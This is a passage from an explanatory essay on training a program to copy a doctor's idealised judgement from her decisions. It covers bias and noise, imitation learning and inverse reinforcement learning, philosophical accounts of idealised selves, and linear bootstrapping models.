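# Learning a person's idealised judgement from their decisions

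## The proposal to copy a person's judgement without its lapses

A digital duplicate is a partial digital recreation of a real person that can act without that person's direct control. The ethicists John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term in this sense in a 2024 paper, which Danaher introduced in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A duplicate reproduces only some of a person's attributes. Some duplicates copy a face or a voice, as the digital versions of Abba do. Others copy a way of thinking, such as a program that researchers built, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's consent, to answer questions in his manner. A duplicate can have a single task or a broad range of them. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) add that what a duplicate reproduces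 depends on how its makers train it, and they list medical decision-making among the proposed uses.

Danaher and Nyholm name seven potential benefits of duplicates, and the last is better decisions. They say that people have emotional biases, that their performance varies, and that nobody who is sleepy or drunk decides in a fully reflective and rational way. In principle, then, someone could create a duplicate that represents an idealised, rational version of its original and helps at such moments. Their example is a doctor who has just woken up, or is near the end of a long shift, and whose duplicate helps her with a diagnosis. They add that at least one major research project is working towards this.

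They do not develop the idea or give a method for getting from the copy to the ideal. Their paper did not need one, because they were looking for a principle for when duplicates are permissible and listed benefits only so that they could apply it. Roughly, the principle permits a duplicate when the original consents, the duplicate does some good, people know what they are dealing with, someone has limited the risks, and the occasion does not call for the real person. Anyone who wants to build the doctor's duplicate does need a method, because a program that learns from her past decisions also learns from the ones she made on bad nights.

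This benefit is also in some tension with another part of their paper, which counts duplicates that represent their originals badly among the harms. Hurshman and colleagues likewise list misrepresentation as a risk. But an idealised duplicate departs from its original on purpose. When it scores a patient differently from the doctor, it may be correcting her or misrepresenting her, and an outside observer can't tell which. A program that keeps too little of the doctor's judgement stops being her duplicate and becomes what Danaher and Nyholm call a novel artificial being, which represents nobody in particular. The builder therefore has to say which departures count as corrections, and needs some terms to do so.

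### Competence, noise and bias

A person's idealised judgement is what that person would judge without certain faults, and the term means little until someone specifies the faults. Removing them should leave the person's competence, which is the knowledge, skill and values that her judgements express when nothing interferes. The faults are noise, which is variation in one person's judgements of the same case across occasions, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging those judgements.

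For example, a hypothetical doctor scores arriving patients for urgency on a scale from 0 to 100. For one kind of patient, whose true urgency is 60, her scores average 66, with a standard deviation of 8. Her bias is therefore 6 points, and her noise has a variance of 8², or 64.

The usual measure of her total error is the mean squared error: take the distance of each score from 60, square it, and average the squares. Any one of her scores equals 60 + 6 + e, where e is the accident of the occasion, with an average of zero. Its squared distance from the truth is (6 + e)², which is 36 + 12e + e². Over many occasions the middle term averages to nothing and e² averages to 64. What is left is

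mean squared error = bias² + noise variance = 6² + 8² = 100.

Because the cross term drops out, bias and noise contribute separately to the mean squared error, and a builder can reduce either one alone. A copy that removes only the noise gives such a patient 66 every time, and its mean squared error is 36. If the copy instead removes only the bias, its scores scatter around 60 with an error of 64, so noise accounts for more of this doctor's error than bias does.

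Removing noise does not always lead to better decisions, however. Suppose the hospital admits everyone who scores 65 or more, so a patient with a true urgency of 60 should go home. If the doctor's scores follow a bell curve, she wrongly admits such a patient about 55 per cent of the time. The noiseless copy always gives the patient 66, so it makes the mistake every time. The copy without bias makes it about 27 per cent of the time. But if the hospital uses the scores only to rank patients, adding 6 points to everyone changes nothing, and all the errors in the ranking come from noise. Mean squared error is a good general measure of how far the scores are from the truth, but a builder has to know how the scores will be used before deciding whether to reduce bias or noise.

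Tiredness, the lapse in Danaher and Nyholm's example, affects medical decisions in at least one specialty. Emil Persson and colleagues studied orthopaedic surgeons deciding whether to operate, in a setting where chance plausibly determined which patients got which time slots. According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons’ clinical decision making* (2019), surgeons were 33 percentage points less likely to schedule an operation for patients they met towards the end of a shift than for those they saw first. Because the allocation was nearly random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the gap. The result does not show which decisions were right. The tired surgeons may have turned away people who needed an operation, or the fresh ones may have operated too readily. The finding also may not apply to other doctors. Gustav Tinghög,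 one of the researchers, told Linköping University (2019) that more work was needed on specialties other than orthopaedics.

Tiredness contributes to both noise and bias. Suppose the invented doctor is tired on a quarter of her shifts, and that patients with a true urgency of 60 get 64 from her on average when she is rested and 72 when she is tired. Her overall average is still 66. The gap between her two states accounts for 12 of the 64 points of noise variance (a quarter times three quarters times 8²) and 2 of her 6 points of bias. A copy of the rested doctor, otherwise as variable as she is, would have a mean squared error of 4² + 52 = 68. If the builder also averages out the remaining variation, the error falls to 16, which comes from the 4 points of bias she has even when rested. "As she would judge when rested" and "as she would judge without error" are therefore different targets,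 and Danaher and Nyholm's phrase "idealised, rational version" covers both.

A builder who wants a program to copy a doctor's rested judgement has to identify which of her recorded decisions she made while rested. This may be possible even where nobody logged how long she had been awake. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired* describes research that found that tired doctors write more formulaic notes, with fewer first-person pronouns and fewer expressions such as "I think". The fatigue predicted from the text correlated with overnight shifts and high patient volumes. Such predictions could help to flag doubtful entries, though a formulaic note is weak evidence that the decision it records was wrong. A program trained to imitate doctors' notes may also learn to write as they do when tired.

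### Copying what she does and inferring what she wants

Machine learning offers two main ways to learn from a person's decisions. The simpler is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each situation. Here a situation is whatever the doctor knew about a patient, such as age, pulse and complaint, and a choice is a score. In the most basic version, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the policy so that the scores she actually gave in each situation become more probable. How much of her error the copy inherits depends on how the builder uses it. Suppose the policy learns her habits perfectly. If the builder draws a score at random from its probabilities, the copy reproduces both her noise and her bias, and its mean squared error is 100, like hers. If the builder instead takes the average score under those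 probabilities, the copy gives 66 and its error is 36. Neither method removes her bias, because the records don't show which of her decisions were mistaken.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed behaviour. It represents these aims as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. For the doctor, the reward function might assign one number to treating a sick patient in time and another to giving a bed to someone who did not need it. The inference also requires a planner, the assumed process that turns a reward function into a policy. One common assumption is that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward the choice brings and β measures how reliably the doctor picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes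 close to always choosing the option she values most. The program searches for the reward function that makes her recorded decisions most probable, and can then use it to pursue her aims without repeating her mistakes.

This appears much closer to what Danaher and Nyholm had in mind, but inverse reinforcement learning can separate the doctor's aims from her mistakes only as well as the assumed planner describes how she makes them. If the builder assumes that her only mistakes are random slips, the program has to explain a steady excess of 6 points as something she wants, perhaps because she has a strong aversion to missing a sick patient. She may have that aversion, or she may be misreading one symptom and would be glad to have the error corrected.

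### Judgements with a criterion and judgements of value

The sums about the doctor relied on a true urgency of 60, which someone has to supply. That figure is a criterion, meaning an outcome or standard outside the person against which a judgement can be scored. Some judgements have one, such as the doctor's prediction that a patient will deteriorate within a day. The hospital can check this a day later, though imperfectly, because a high score brings early treatment, which may prevent the decline she predicted. Other judgements have no criterion. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide who should get a kidney. Medical records can later show how long the kidney lasted, but not whether the surgeon was right to prefer a younger patient to one who had waited longer.

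Many working judgements combine predictions with values. A doctor's urgency score may reflect both how likely a patient is to get worse, which can be checked against what happens, and how much it matters if one person waits so that another does not, which has no outcome to check it against. A model builder who treats the whole score as a prediction will count some of the doctor's values as bias.

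Noise can be measured by having the doctor judge the same case several times, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. A copy can therefore be scored directly only on judgements that can be checked against a right answer. For judgements of value, the best available standard is some further judgement, either the doctor's own after reflection or other people's. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a project in which Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong propose algorithms that draw on the moral judgements of many people, as a resource for individuals. Such algorithms could well improve a surgeon's decisions, but if they set the standard for a copy of her judgement, every value she does not share with the majority would count as an error.

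Without a criterion, even noise is harder to identify. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), a conference paper listed on Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* page, observes that methods for building people's moral preferences into AI assume those preferences are fixed, though they often change. If the surgeon favours the younger patient in January but in June favours the one who has waited longer, she may have been inconsistent or she may have changed her mind. Averaging the two decisions would be sensible if she was inconsistent, but if she changed her mind, it would give her a view she has never held.

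Where a criterion exists and the hospital has kept good records of outcomes, it could train a program on those outcomes instead of the doctor's decisions. Danaher and Nyholm concede something similar about employers, who may prefer a system optimised for the task to one that recreates a worker's shortcomings. There can still be reasons to learn from the doctor, for instance if outcomes are rare or slow to arrive and her judgements are plentiful. But the strongest reason to copy a particular person is that the decision depends on that person's values, and in those cases it is hardest to tell whether the copy has improved on the original.

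### What the builder has to do

The first step is to choose a target. For the doctor, this means listing which faults to remove (such as her tiredness and her tendency to score breathless patients too high) and which features to keep even if colleagues disagree with them. It also means separating the judgements that have a criterion from those that don't.

The builder can measure noise by showing the doctor some old cases again, and can reduce it with a model that gives the same answer to the same case. Bias is harder to correct, because the builder needs outcomes to compare her decisions with, a well-founded account of how she errs, or her own word on which past decisions she regrets. A language model that already has general medical knowledge may be the starting point for the copy, but it has errors that did not come from the doctor.

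The builder then has to test the copy in two ways, using cases that were not part of the training. The copy should come closer to the criterion than the doctor does in cases that have one. In the other cases, she should be able to recognise the copy's decisions, including those that differ from hers, as what she would have wanted to decide. A copy could pass the first test by being a good medical program that has nothing to do with her, and the second by making decisions that flatter her.

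## Deciding which judgement the copy should aim at

A builder has at least five judgements to choose from. One is the average target, the mean score the doctor would give the same patient over many ordinary shifts, good and bad. Her past scores are direct evidence of it.

The rested target is her average score under stated good conditions, say after a night's sleep and with ten minutes for each patient. It is an average because her scores vary even when she is rested. The builder needs to know which past scores she gave in those conditions, and also needs her scores for similar patients in good and bad conditions. If sicker people arrive at night, simply comparing her day and night scores will mix up the effect of her tiredness with the effect of their illness.

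The informed target is what the doctor would judge if she knew every relevant fact and had thought it all through. She has never been in that position, so her records contain no examples of such judgements. The builder can show her outcomes and colleagues' arguments, give her time, and record what she then says, but this only shows how she judges with somewhat more information. The builder must extrapolate from that to her fully informed judgement. The aspirational target is the judgement of the doctor she wishes to be. The main evidence for it is her own account of what she admires and regrets, and people may flatter themselves in such accounts. The criterion target is the score that best predicts what happens to the patient. The evidence for it is patient outcomes, so the builder may not need the doctor's judgements at all.

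Suppose a breathless man in his seventies comes in. He lives alone and asks for nothing. He is one of the patients whose urgency is 60 by the hospital's measure, and the doctor gives such patients 66 on average and 64 when rested. If she saw a year of outcomes, she would find that breathlessness alarms her more than it should, and would take 4 points off her rested score. If she then thought about what happens when a man gets worse at home alone, she would add 7. She also admires a former teacher who looked out for patients who didn't speak up, and the doctor she wishes to be would add 6 points to her rested score because he asks for nothing. That doctor still overrates breathlessness, because nobody has told her that she does. All these figures are invented, like the rest of hers.

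| Target | Score | With admission at 65 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 66 | admit | her past scores |
| Rested | 64 | send home | past scores, with records of her condition |
| Informed | 67 | admit | her revised judgements after seeing more |
| Aspirational | 70 | admit | her own account of what she admires |
| Criterion | 60 | send home | patients' outcomes |

The average and informed targets would both lead to admitting this man, but for different reasons. For a similar patient with family at home, the average score stays at 66 while the informed score falls to 60. A builder who tested the copy only on men who live alone could easily mistake one target for the other.

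### Competence and performance

One could treat the rested score as showing what the doctor can really do and the tired ones as lapses. Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He called a speaker's knowledge of a language competence, and her use of it on actual occasions performance. On Stich's account of the idea in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), a speaker has internalised rules that determine which strings of words are grammatical in her dialect. She sometimes breaks these rules because her tongue slips, her memory fails or her attention wanders. Such errors reveal something about how she uses the rules, but they don't show that the rules are defective.

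L. Jonathan Cohen's *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008) applied the distinction to reasoning. Psychologists had been reporting that people reason badly in systematic ways. In one experiment that Stich describes, subjects saw four half-covered cards and had to name the ones they must uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Five of 128 university students gave the correct answer, which is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right.

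Cohen thought that no such result could show that people are fundamentally irrational. He argued that a theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on intuitions about particular inferences, and that the theorist looks for the simplest principles that capture most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe the competence behind people's reasoning starts from the same intuitions and idealises them in the same way. The two theories are therefore the same, so a normal adult's competence must match the norms. On this view, all the mistakes people make are errors of performance.

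If Cohen were right, the builder could remove whatever interferes with the doctor's reasoning and trust what remained. Stich objects that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, as they do in their dialects, and that some of these competences may be poor. Most people, for example, ignore regression to the mean. A patient with an extreme blood-pressure reading tends to have a less extreme one next time, treated or not, and a doctor who never learned this will overreact to first readings even when nothing interferes with her reasoning. Stich says that sensible people who find the principle counterintuitive come to distrust their own intuition when they learn that experts in statistics accept it, which brings in a standard from outside the person.

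Some of the evidence partly supports Cohen. 22 of 24 subjects solved a problem of the same logical form as the card task when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, so people can make the inference with at least some subject matter. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, points out that people recognise sound conclusions much better than they produce them. The doctor might likewise accept a better score that she would not have given unprompted. *Reason and Rationality* sets out a pessimistic reading, on which ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and fall back on rough heuristics. The builder only needs the question to be empirical. The rested doctor's predictions have to be checked against outcomes, and her competence may turn out to include the error about breathlessness.

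With values, though, a builder who wants a copy of one doctor doesn't need to decide whose values are right, because the copy is supposed to have hers. The builder can therefore leave open a question that troubles Stich. He notes that in ethics, too, balancing intuitions against principles would probably lead different people to different theories, and he is dissatisfied with the reply that each theory is right for its owner.

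### Dispositions to err

The builder still has to infer the doctor's competence from what she does or would do. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a reason to think that even complete knowledge of her dispositions would not be enough. The argument is about meaning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, rather than as a straightforward interpretation of the text.

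Kripke considers someone who has never added a number as large as 57. He defines a function, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. Her answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 if she has meant plus all along and 5 if she has meant quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

The natural reply is that she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long for her to take in, and that she is disposed to make mistakes. If "plus" means whatever function fits a person's answers, then someone who regularly forgets to carry means some peculiar function by it and computes that function perfectly. To say that she means addition and gets it wrong, we must already know which function she means.

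The rested doctor gives breathless patients 4 points too many. Even a complete list of what she would do in every possible situation, which no hospital has, would include those points without showing that they are a mistake. A doctor who misreads the symptom would produce the same list as one who thinks that struggling for breath is itself a reason to be seen sooner, and who therefore makes no mistake. Machine-learning researchers have since proved a related formal result about inferring preferences from choices.

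Defining the target as what she would do if nothing interfered is circular if "interference" means whatever makes her answers wrong. The builder can avoid this by describing the conditions without mentioning correctness, for instance by hours of sleep or the number of people waiting. Kripke's problem therefore doesn't rule out the rested target, though the rested score may be wrong, since people make mistakes even when well rested. It doesn't rule out the criterion target either, because that standard comes from the patients. It does undermine the hope that the builder could identify her errors from her decisions alone, given enough of them.

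The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* examines two main kinds of direct answer to the sceptical conclusion. Reductive dispositionalists try to pick out the right dispositions without circularity, and non-reductionists deny that facts about meaning need an explanation in other terms. The first approach might help a builder if it came with a test for the right dispositions, but the second may give her nothing to measure even if it is correct.

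### The fully informed adviser

Moral philosophers have described the informed target in some detail. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements in terms of an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer is no particular person, so a copy of it would not be a copy of the doctor. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts from the individual instead. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant information.

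Peter Railton refined this account in 1986, arguing that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of reasons for action, but adds that the ideal self has made its desires more coherent. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires.

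Railton and Smith both have the ideal self advise the actual one. Smith's example is a squash player who is furious after losing. If he were calm, he would cross the court and shake hands, but he would advise his furious self to keep away, since he might hit his opponent. Similarly, the doctor when rested would carry out a delicate procedure herself, but would advise her exhausted self to call a colleague. A copy that reproduces what she does when rested would tell the exhausted doctor to go ahead. When she scores patients, the score she would give when rested is also the one she would advise her exhausted self to give, because a score doesn't depend on who writes it down.

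David Sobel (1994) doubted that full information leaves a person with a single verdict. He argued that to properly compare two ways of living, she has to know what each is like from the inside. But for many people who lead an Amish life, part of what it is like is not having known the alternatives. If she tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, she may have several informed opinions that conflict. Connie Rosati (1995) added that the character that lets someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another, so perhaps no single person could take in everything. Someone who did might have changed so much that the original person could fairly ask why this changed self's opinion should bind her.

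These objections are serious when full information is the standard for how a whole life should go, but they are much weaker against telling the doctor how her breathless patients fared. She can learn that in an afternoon without becoming a different person, and she has good reason to care about what she thinks afterwards. Sobel's objections apply more to the transplant surgeon choosing between a younger patient and one who has waited longer, because she may need to compare what further years would be like for two people whose lives are nothing like hers. A builder can keep a modest version of the informed target by listing the information it includes.

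The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had favoured the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value, but he came to think that "idealised" doesn't specify a single procedure. For example, an altruist might learn that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and bad logic, would turn her into an egoist. Her fully informed self has presumably read it. She regards the novel as brainwashing now, but after reading it she would think it had enlightened her. Reading things in different orders could also lead her to different values.

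Carlsmith looks for a way to settle which procedure is right. A choice independent of anyone's attitudes seems unavailable, because facts don't determine which of two conflicting values should give way, and requiring empathy or a cool head already favours some values over others. The person's present attitudes could decide, but she may be torn about how to improve herself, and her views on that can be mistaken like any others. Letting her idealised attitudes decide would be circular. Endorsement by the self a procedure produces is also a weak test, since successful brainwashing would pass it. He concludes that someone has to choose which hypothetical selves to listen to, and that this choice is itself evaluative.

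Carlsmith still allows that very different procedures might agree on a great deal, and that it can be reasonable to defer to a version of oneself reached by small steps, each of which one would endorse. The builder can test for such agreement by starting some of the doctor's reflection sessions with the outcome data and others with accounts from patients who went home to an empty house. If her score ends near 67 either way, the order has made no difference. If it ends at 61 one way and 70 the other, there is no single informed score to copy, and averaging the two would hide the problem.

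### The inner rational agent

Economists also disagree about whether there is a better judgement behind a person's inconsistent choices. Many behavioural economists treat some of these choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thoma (2020) connects such attempts with economists' anti-paternalist ideal of measuring people's welfare by their own standards, even when their choices are inconsistent.

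*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that the method tacitly treats a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. The economists who use the method describe the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent is rational and give no psychological account of it.

One of their cases comes from an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Students in both groups left with either a mug or money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The way the experimenters put the question is a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much. Consistency requires the two valuations to agree, but it doesn't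 determine which figure is mistaken or what value they should agree on.

Hausman replied in the same journal. He separated the critique into three objections, which were methodological (purified preferences have no psychological basis), epistemological (there is little evidence about them) and normative (policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences). He questioned all three and distinguished his own view of welfare economics from the claims of the economists being criticised. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

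A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, offers purifiers a way to do without the inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This may well answer the charge of bad psychology. It doesn't obviously help with the mug example, since a person's attitudes could be coherent whichever of the two prices she put on the mug.

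Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are fairly uncontroversially mistakes. Households often fail to buy from the cheapest energy supplier when the tariffs are complicated, although the energy is the same, and it is safe to assume that they would rather pay less. This case is easy because the tariffs can be ranked by price, which doesn't depend on the consumer's perceptions. The doctor's predictions are similar, because they can be ranked by outcomes, which don't depend on her. The surgeon's preference between two patients is more like the mug example. If she favours the younger patient when the form lists age first and the other when it lists waiting time first, we can't tell from her decisions which form brings out her real view.

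Another of their cases is closer to tiredness. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of day when someone chooses is not a good reason to want a different snack next week, but they deny that this makes choosing an apple more rational than choosing a Mars bar. By the same reasoning, a difference between the doctor's tired and rested scores doesn't show that the rested ones are better.

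This objection doesn't rule out copying the doctor's rested judgement, as long as the builder makes only modest claims for it. The rested doctor is the ordinary doctor at ten in the morning, with all her usual biases, and the builder can observe her, so she is not an inner agent. But a builder who calls her rested scores her true ones has to justify that. If the scores are predictions, the builder can do so by showing that her rested scores are closer to the actual outcomes than her tired ones. Without such evidence, as with the orthopaedic surgeons, a copy of rested judgement is well defined but not known to be an improvement.

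For judgements of value, the best available argument is probably the doctor's own agreement, if she gives it in both states. A surgeon woken at three in the morning may well say she would rather leave the choice to herself at ten, and at ten she would say the same. This is better support than the self-endorsement that Carlsmith finds too easy to come by, because the self that loses the decision also consents. The hungry worker might not agree to let their well-fed self choose the snack. The builder can find out whether the doctor agrees in both states by asking her at the end of some night shifts as well as on her days off.

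The builder can use different targets for different parts of the score. For the breathless man, the builder could estimate his risk from outcomes, which gives 60, and use the doctor's rested judgement to decide what else should count. She has never added points for living alone, so a copy made this way would send him home. Seven more points would get him admitted, so before training the copy, the builder should ask her whether living alone should add that many.

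## Measuring a person's noise and averaging it out with a simple model

A builder who has chosen the doctor's average or rested judgement as the target needs to know how much her single scores differ from it. Her ordinary records can't show this, because no two patients are quite alike and any difference between two scores may reflect a difference between the patients. So the builder has to show her some cases twice.

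### Showing her the same case again

The builder has to disguise the repeated cases, or she will remember what she said. The builder can change the patient's name and other details that don't affect urgency, mix the old cases with new ones, and let some time pass. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of ways to turn an expert's judgements into a statistical rule, suggests that a week is probably enough for moderately complex tasks.

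Suppose the builder does this and subtracts the doctor's second score for each case from her first. Each score is her average for that patient plus a random error. The averages cancel, leaving the difference between the two errors. Each error has a variance of 64, so if they are independent, the difference has a variance of 128 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. Dividing that by √2 gives her noise, 8 points. With 50 repeated cases, this estimate would usually be within about 1.6 points of the true value. But the 6 points by which she overrates such patients are in both scores and also cancel, so no number of repeats will reveal them.

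The two sittings should fall on different shifts. Of the 64 points of noise variance, 12 come from the gap between her rested and her tired scores. If she gives both scores on the same shift, she is equally tired for both, and the builder measures a variance of only 52 and estimates her noise at 7.2 instead of 8. The builder can also check whether the second scores are higher or lower than the first on average. If they are, her standard has moved between the sittings, and the builder should find out why before averaging the two.

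Retest agreement on yes-or-no decisions is harder to interpret than agreement on scores. Armstrong describes a study by Robert Libby (1976), who asked loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt and repeated 10 of the companies. The officers gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time. Some judged everything in one sitting, so memory may have raised the figure. It also depends on how many of the companies were close calls. If the hospital admits at 65, the invented doctor will make the same decision twice only about half the time for a patient she scores at 66 on average, and almost always for one she scores at 90, even though her scores are equally noisy for both.

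In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation within one person "occasion noise", to distinguish it from disagreement between people. Averaging can reduce it. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone. The gain was larger when people guessed again after three weeks than when they did so immediately, probably because guesses made close together share more of their error.

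Averaging two independent scores from the doctor would halve the noise variance to 32 and cut her mean squared error from 100 to 68. Averaging four would cut it to 52, but no number of scores would bring it below 36, the square of her bias. She can't score a waiting patient on four different shifts, but a statistical model can get a similar effect from scores she has already given to other patients, if the builder can tell which part of the variation in those scores is noise.

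### Lapses that don't average out, and reasons that look like lapses

The effect of tiredness doesn't average out if the doctor is tired more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Suppose that people who have fallen at home tend to arrive late in night shifts, so that she is tired for three quarters of them, compared with a quarter of patients in general. If she gives average scores of 64 when rested and 72 when tired, patients who have fallen will average 70, while patients in general with the same urgency will average 66. A model trained on her records will add about 4 points for a fall, as if she thought falls were urgent in themselves. Her tiredness biases these data, and collecting more records of the same kind would only make the builder more confident in the wrong figure. The builder can separate the effect of tiredness from that of a fall by showing her the same fall cases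 at ten in the morning and at the end of a night shift.

The opposite mistake is to treat something the doctor did for a reason as noise. She can see that a patient is grey in the face or struggling to follow a conversation, but the hospital's records may contain only age, pulse, breathing rate and complaint. If two patients have identical records and she scores the grey-faced one 15 points higher, a model that has only the records will treat those points as noise. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues met the same difficulty with bail judges, who see the defendant as well as the file.

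Repeated cases also show how much of a model's error is due to noise. Suppose that over all her patients, the doctor's scores have a standard deviation of 16 (a variance of 256). A model that uses the recorded facts accounts for 144 of this variance and misses 112. The repeats show that 64 of the missed 112 is noise. She would reproduce the other 48 if she saw the same patients again, so it must come from things she notices that the records lack, or from ways of using the records that the model can't express. Without repeats, the model's builder might conclude that all 112 is noise.

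This works only if the repeated case contains whatever she reacted to. If the builder shows her typed summaries, she can't see that a patient is grey in the face, and the retest measures how noisy she is at judging summaries. A video of the patient would be better, though she may well recognise a face more easily than a list of numbers.

### A linear copy of the doctor

The simplest copy of a person's judgement is a weighted sum. The builder takes the doctor's past scores, together with the facts she had about each patient, and looks for the formula

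score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

that comes closest to the scores she gave. Each x is a cue, meaning a piece of information such as the patient's pulse, and each b is the weight of that cue. The usual method is least squares, which picks the numbers that make the squared gaps between formula and scores as small as possible in total. The builder then uses the formula in her place. Robyn Dawes, the psychologist whose later work on irrationality came up in connection with competence, named this bootstrapping. It has nothing to do with the statistical technique of the same name, which resamples data.

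The formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. It also contains very little of the noise in the doctor's scores, because each weight is fitted to all of them, and the slips that push some scores up mostly cancel out those that push others down. If the builder fits six numbers (a constant and five weights) to 300 of her scores, and a weighted sum describes her well, her slips add an average variance of 64 × 6/300, or about 1.3, to the formula's scores for those patients, compared with 64 in a single score of her own. The formula keeps her bias, however. If she scores everyone 6 points too high, the constant is 6 points too high, and if she overrates breathlessness, its weight is too large.

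Research of this kind began in 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, used earlier data in which experts had rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. Armstrong reports that a formula for a typical expert matched the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, so a formula can copy a person's judgement well even when that judgement is poor. The formula also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

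Forty years later Edward Bowman found a more encouraging result in business. He studied managers' decisions about production and workforce size in companies that made ice cream, chocolate, sweets and paint. Armstrong says that in three of the four cases, a formula fitted to the managers' own past decisions would have improved on what they decided.

The best-known test concerns psychiatric diagnosis. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had seen 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and had rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg could check these ratings against the diagnoses of hospitals and clinics, which had classed every patient as clearly one or the other. The psychologists believed that the difference lay in the pattern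 across all 11 scores. If so, a formula that only adds up separate scores should have done badly.

Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then correlated both the ratings and the formula's scores with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's correlation was 0.28 and the typical formula's was 0.31. The gain was small, but Dawes reports in his 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. A fair comparison also requires testing the formulas on patients who were not used to fit them. Armstrong reports that when Goldberg fitted the formulas on 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they were more accurate than 79 per cent of the psychologists. When he used only 86 patients to fit them, they were more accurate than 72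 per cent.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. These averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula could remove little more, and it still lost anything useful the psychologists had seen in the patterns.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg's explanation of these results starts from an equation that Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues worked out in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker rewrote in the same year. It belongs to Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person can judge an outcome only through cues, somewhat as one sees an object through a lens. In Tucker's version,

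r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

where

- r is the person's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes;
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that fits them best;
- Rs is the predictability of the person, the correlation between her judgements and the weighted sum of cues that fits those best;
- G is the correlation between these two weighted sums, and so measures how well her weights match the ones that predict the outcome;
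- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums miss, which is the rest of the outcome and the rest of her judgement.

We can derive the equation by putting judgements and outcomes on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1. The doctor's judgement is then a weighted sum with a standard deviation of Rs plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − Rs²). The outcome splits in the same way, with Re in place of Rs. Least squares always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, so neither remainder is correlated with either weighted sum. The two weighted sums therefore contribute G·Re·Rs to r, and the two remainders contribute the rest.

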